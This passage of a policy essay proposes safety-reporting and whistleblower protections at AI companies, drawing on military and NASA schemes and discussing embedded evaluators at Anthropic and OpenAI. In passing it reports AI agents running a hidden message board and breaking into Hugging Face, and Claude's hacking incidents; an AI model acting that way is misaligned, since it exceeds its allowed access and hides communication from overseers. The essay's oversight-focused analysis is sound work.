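The military's independent prosecutors have not yet won noticeably more trust from servicewomen than the rest of the system has, so independent decision-makers at a company may not quickly win trust from staff either. They may still make better decisions, even if staff are slow to notice.

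### Matching reports about the same problem

A single odd log entry can seem unimportant. If OpenAI had connected the May and June sightings of its agents' message board, it might have responded differently in July.

The military's CATCH programme matches reports by suspect. An AI company should match them mainly by system, tagging each report with the model, server, training run or test involved. The confidential adviser could search these tags too. When two entries matched, she would tell each person that someone else had raised a similar concern and ask whether they now wanted to make a formal report. This might reassure people who doubt their own judgement.

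CATCH draws on reports from a very large organisation. A company with 15 reports a year would have far fewer to compare, although its staff work on far fewer systems. Pooling reports across companies would produce more matches and might reveal, for instance, that several developers had used the same faulty test environment.

Matching can also expose people. If only three engineers have access to a server, telling one of them about a match reveals that the other reporter is one of the remaining two. In such a case, the adviser should leave out the tags or ask the first person for permission before mentioning the match.

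### Protection for minor rule-breaking

The engineer may have discovered the skipped test while using a login that a colleague lent her. Reporting it would then mean confessing to a security breach and getting her colleague into trouble.

An AI company could promise not to discipline anyone for a minor breach revealed by a good-faith report. The military makes a similar promise to victims of sexual assault, but they have to report before they can be sure it covers them. An AI company could avoid this flaw by letting the engineer describe the breach to the confidential adviser. The adviser would get a binding answer from the independent recipient on whether the promise applies before giving anyone the engineer's name.

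The rule should come with examples. It might cover borrowed logins, files opened by accident and the engineer's own failure to complete a step in a test. It should not cover deleting evidence or giving an unreleased model's design to a rival. If Jasmine Wang's account of the executive's email at OpenAI is right, a rule like this would have stopped the company from holding that incident against her, though it would not have settled the other allegations.

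Some people would report trivial concerns to escape punishment for something unrelated. NASA has a similar problem, since pilots can file reports partly to protect themselves from punishment. The company could limit this by protecting people only for breaches connected with their concern, and never for deliberate harm. It would still forgive a few people who did not deserve it, but that seems worth it to hear about a dangerous model.

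### Deadlines and answers

A veteran in *Institutional Courage in Healthcare* said accountability meant telling officials "you have X amount of days to respond". The right number of days depends on how quickly the danger can develop. Suppose someone at OpenAI had filed a misconduct report about the message board on June 27, when an alert led responders to it. OpenAI's promised 30-day update would have been due on July 27, 16 days after the agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

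A company could use a timetable like this one:

| Time after the report | What the company owes the reporter |
|---|---|
| Same day | A decision on whether to pause anything |
| 2 business days | Confirmation, and the name of the person handling the report |
| 7 days | Whether there will be an investigation, and why |
| 30 days, then monthly | An update on progress |
| 90 days | A written result with reasons, and a chance to appeal |

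If the company misses a deadline for handling a report, the report should go automatically to the board committee. Google DeepMind has said its staff can escalate an overdue report themselves, but this requires a nervous person to complain a second time.

Short deadlines can also produce hasty rejections, as critics of the Pentagon's new seven-day credibility test fear. So although the company should have to answer within seven days, the engineer should not have to prove her case by then. Privacy may prevent the company from telling her whom it disciplined, but it can still tell her that it ran the missing test on Tuesday and what the result was.

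Psychologists who study courts, policing and workplaces have found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they consider the process fair. This is indirect evidence for explaining decisions to the people who file safety reports, since few of those studies concern such reports. But an engineer who hears nothing back has little reason to believe anyone read her report.

### Outside review before a dismissal

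A company can punish someone months after a report and give another reason. To guard against this, an outside employment lawyer could review any dismissal, demotion or bonus cut proposed for an employee for at least a year after they raise a concern. The lawyer would see the evidence and check how the company had treated others who did the same thing. Outsiders could not make that comparison after OpenAI's October dismissals.

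The armed forces have had a limited safeguard against retaliation since Congress ordered one in 2013. A service member who faces involuntary discharge within a year of making an unrestricted report can ask a general or admiral to review whether the discharge is retaliation. But that officer belongs to the same service, and the member has to ask for the review.

Anonymous reports make this harder, because the personnel department can't request a review if it doesn't know that the person has reported. It could send every proposed dismissal to the independent recipient, who would check the names against a private list of people who have reported. If the recipient delayed only the dismissals of people on the list, each delay would identify someone who had reported, so the recipient should also pick some other dismissals at random for review.

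Reviews would take time, and a few employees might report something only to make themselves harder to dismiss. The company could suspend a suspected spy's access at once and keep paying the person until the review ended. It could also limit reviews to two weeks so that an ordinary dismissal did not take months.

### Published outcomes and the people who stay silent

Staff who have never used a channel need some way to judge it. AIWI suggests publishing figures on how satisfied reporters were, how many appealed and how the share of anonymous reports changes over time. Published information also lets people compare companies. AIWI cites a Dutch evaluation that covered whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies and ranked Google among the bottom three.

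Publishing figures on reports might also lead managers to discourage reporting to keep the numbers down, and at a company with two cases a year it could expose the people involved. A company with so few cases could combine several years into one total. Even complete figures would leave out people who told nobody, so the company also needs a confidential survey.

Suppose 500 of an AI company's 1,000 staff answer a survey. Of these, 30 (6%) say they saw a reportable safety incident in the past year. If the other 500 are similar, about 60 people saw one. The company logged 15 reports, so the reporting rate is 15 divided by 60, or 25%.

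Chance makes that estimate less certain. If the 500 respondents were effectively a random half of the staff, the standard error of the 6% would be:

√(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 500) × √(500 ÷ 999) ≈ 0.0075

The second square root reduces the error because the survey covered half the company, so only the other half is unknown. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 4.5% to 7.5%. That means roughly 45 to 75 people saw an incident, and the reporting rate is between 20% and 33%.

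The calculation assumes that a different employee made each of the 15 reports, and that the survey and the log cover the same year and use the same definition of an incident. If one engineer filed four of the reports, the true rate would be lower. The rate also measures the share of witnesses who reported, which can be much lower than the share of incidents reported. If 60 people each saw one of ten incidents, with six witnesses to each, and one person reported each incident, the company would have heard about all ten even though the reporting rate was only 17%.

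People who don't answer may also differ from those who do. Frightened staff might avoid the survey, or people who saw nothing might not bother with it. The table shows how much this could affect the results.

| Share of non-respondents who saw an incident | Total who saw one | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 50% |
| 3% | 45 | 33% |
| 6% | 60 | 25% |
| 12% | 90 | 17% |

The survey should therefore also ask the 30 witnesses whether they reported what they saw. If 15 (50%) say yes but the log implies a reporting rate of 25%, either the non-respondents differ from the respondents or many people count telling a manager as a report. The Pentagon has a similar gap between its official reporting rate and service members' own answers.

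An outside organisation should run the survey and keep the individual answers. If the results show that two people on a team of six saw an incident, their manager may well guess who they are, so the company should see no separate results for groups with fewer than, say, ten respondents. The outside organisation also has to make sure the company can't work out a small team's results by subtraction. If the company total is 30 and every other team's results add up to 28, the missing team has two. Combining small teams' results prevents this, but it would also hide a bad manager in one of them.

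### Could embedded assessors receive reports?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to employees'. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that these evaluators would check whether companies kept their safety commitments and would "report incidents". An engineer with evidence of a skipped test might reasonably think the evaluators are the people to tell.

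Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they assess.

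METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the removal. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the missing material, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined to supply it because the material could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

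OpenAI made agreements with four organisations in November:

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; may explain publicly how limits affected its work |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
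| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, without payment; may publish nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish findings |

The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce, and the OpenAI statements reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

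OpenAI's rules on Apollo's contact with staff make Apollo a poor place to take a concern. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The employee would probably lose her confidentiality before she had explained the problem. After the October dismissals, few of her colleagues are likely to take that risk.

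Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule reduces the risk of publishing an employee's mistake, which would be hard to correct, but it also lets OpenAI delay or weaken an embarrassing finding. Apollo's main protection is that it can tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes'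 *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

METR seems better placed at Anthropic, where it had already questioned employees about Claude's hacking incidents. But interviewing staff doesn't give them a protected place to bring a complaint. Gyges argues that METR has too few people, close social ties to AI company staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and METR's willingness to publicise the redactions counts against its being merely a friend of the company. But Anthropic can still revoke METR's authority, because the White House accord is not binding and no law requires Anthropic to keep giving METR access.

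Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions. For staff reports, it would help if companies let any employee speak to an assessor in confidence, promised in writing not to treat the conversation as a leak, and let the assessor take an unredacted concern to the board committee. Transluce's findings already go to OpenAI's committee in full, so the last change would not require a new route.

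### How strong is the evidence for each feature?

Nobody has tested these features against one another, and most of the evidence comes from outside AI. The table lists them from best supported to least.

| Feature | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A recipient the company cannot dismiss | Pilots distrusted the FAA's scheme but have used NASA's since 1976 | NASA is outside the industry; support for protected employees is weaker |
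| Protection for minor rule-breaking | Pilots keep using a system that offers it | Its effect is hard to separate from that of confidentiality |
| A confidential first step | Thousands of service members choose it every year | Some might otherwise have made full reports |
| Deadlines and feedback | Research on fair procedures; interviews with veterans | Mostly indirect, and only 13 veterans |
| Matching separate reports | CATCH had found 203 matches by the end of fiscal 2025 | Nobody has published how many led to a prosecution |
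| An outside investigator and decision-maker | The military's move to independent prosecutors | No clear gain in trust so far |
| Published outcomes | Many Dutch companies publish them | Little sign of whether publication itself builds trust |
| Outside review before dismissal | A limited military version exists | No known results |

Outside review before dismissal is listed last, but it would rank higher by importance because it directly addresses the fear of losing one's job, which no confidential adviser can remove. An AI company could test whether outside review works by introducing it in a randomly chosen half of its divisions. A year later, it could ask staff in all divisions whether they had seen an incident and, if so, whether they had reported it.
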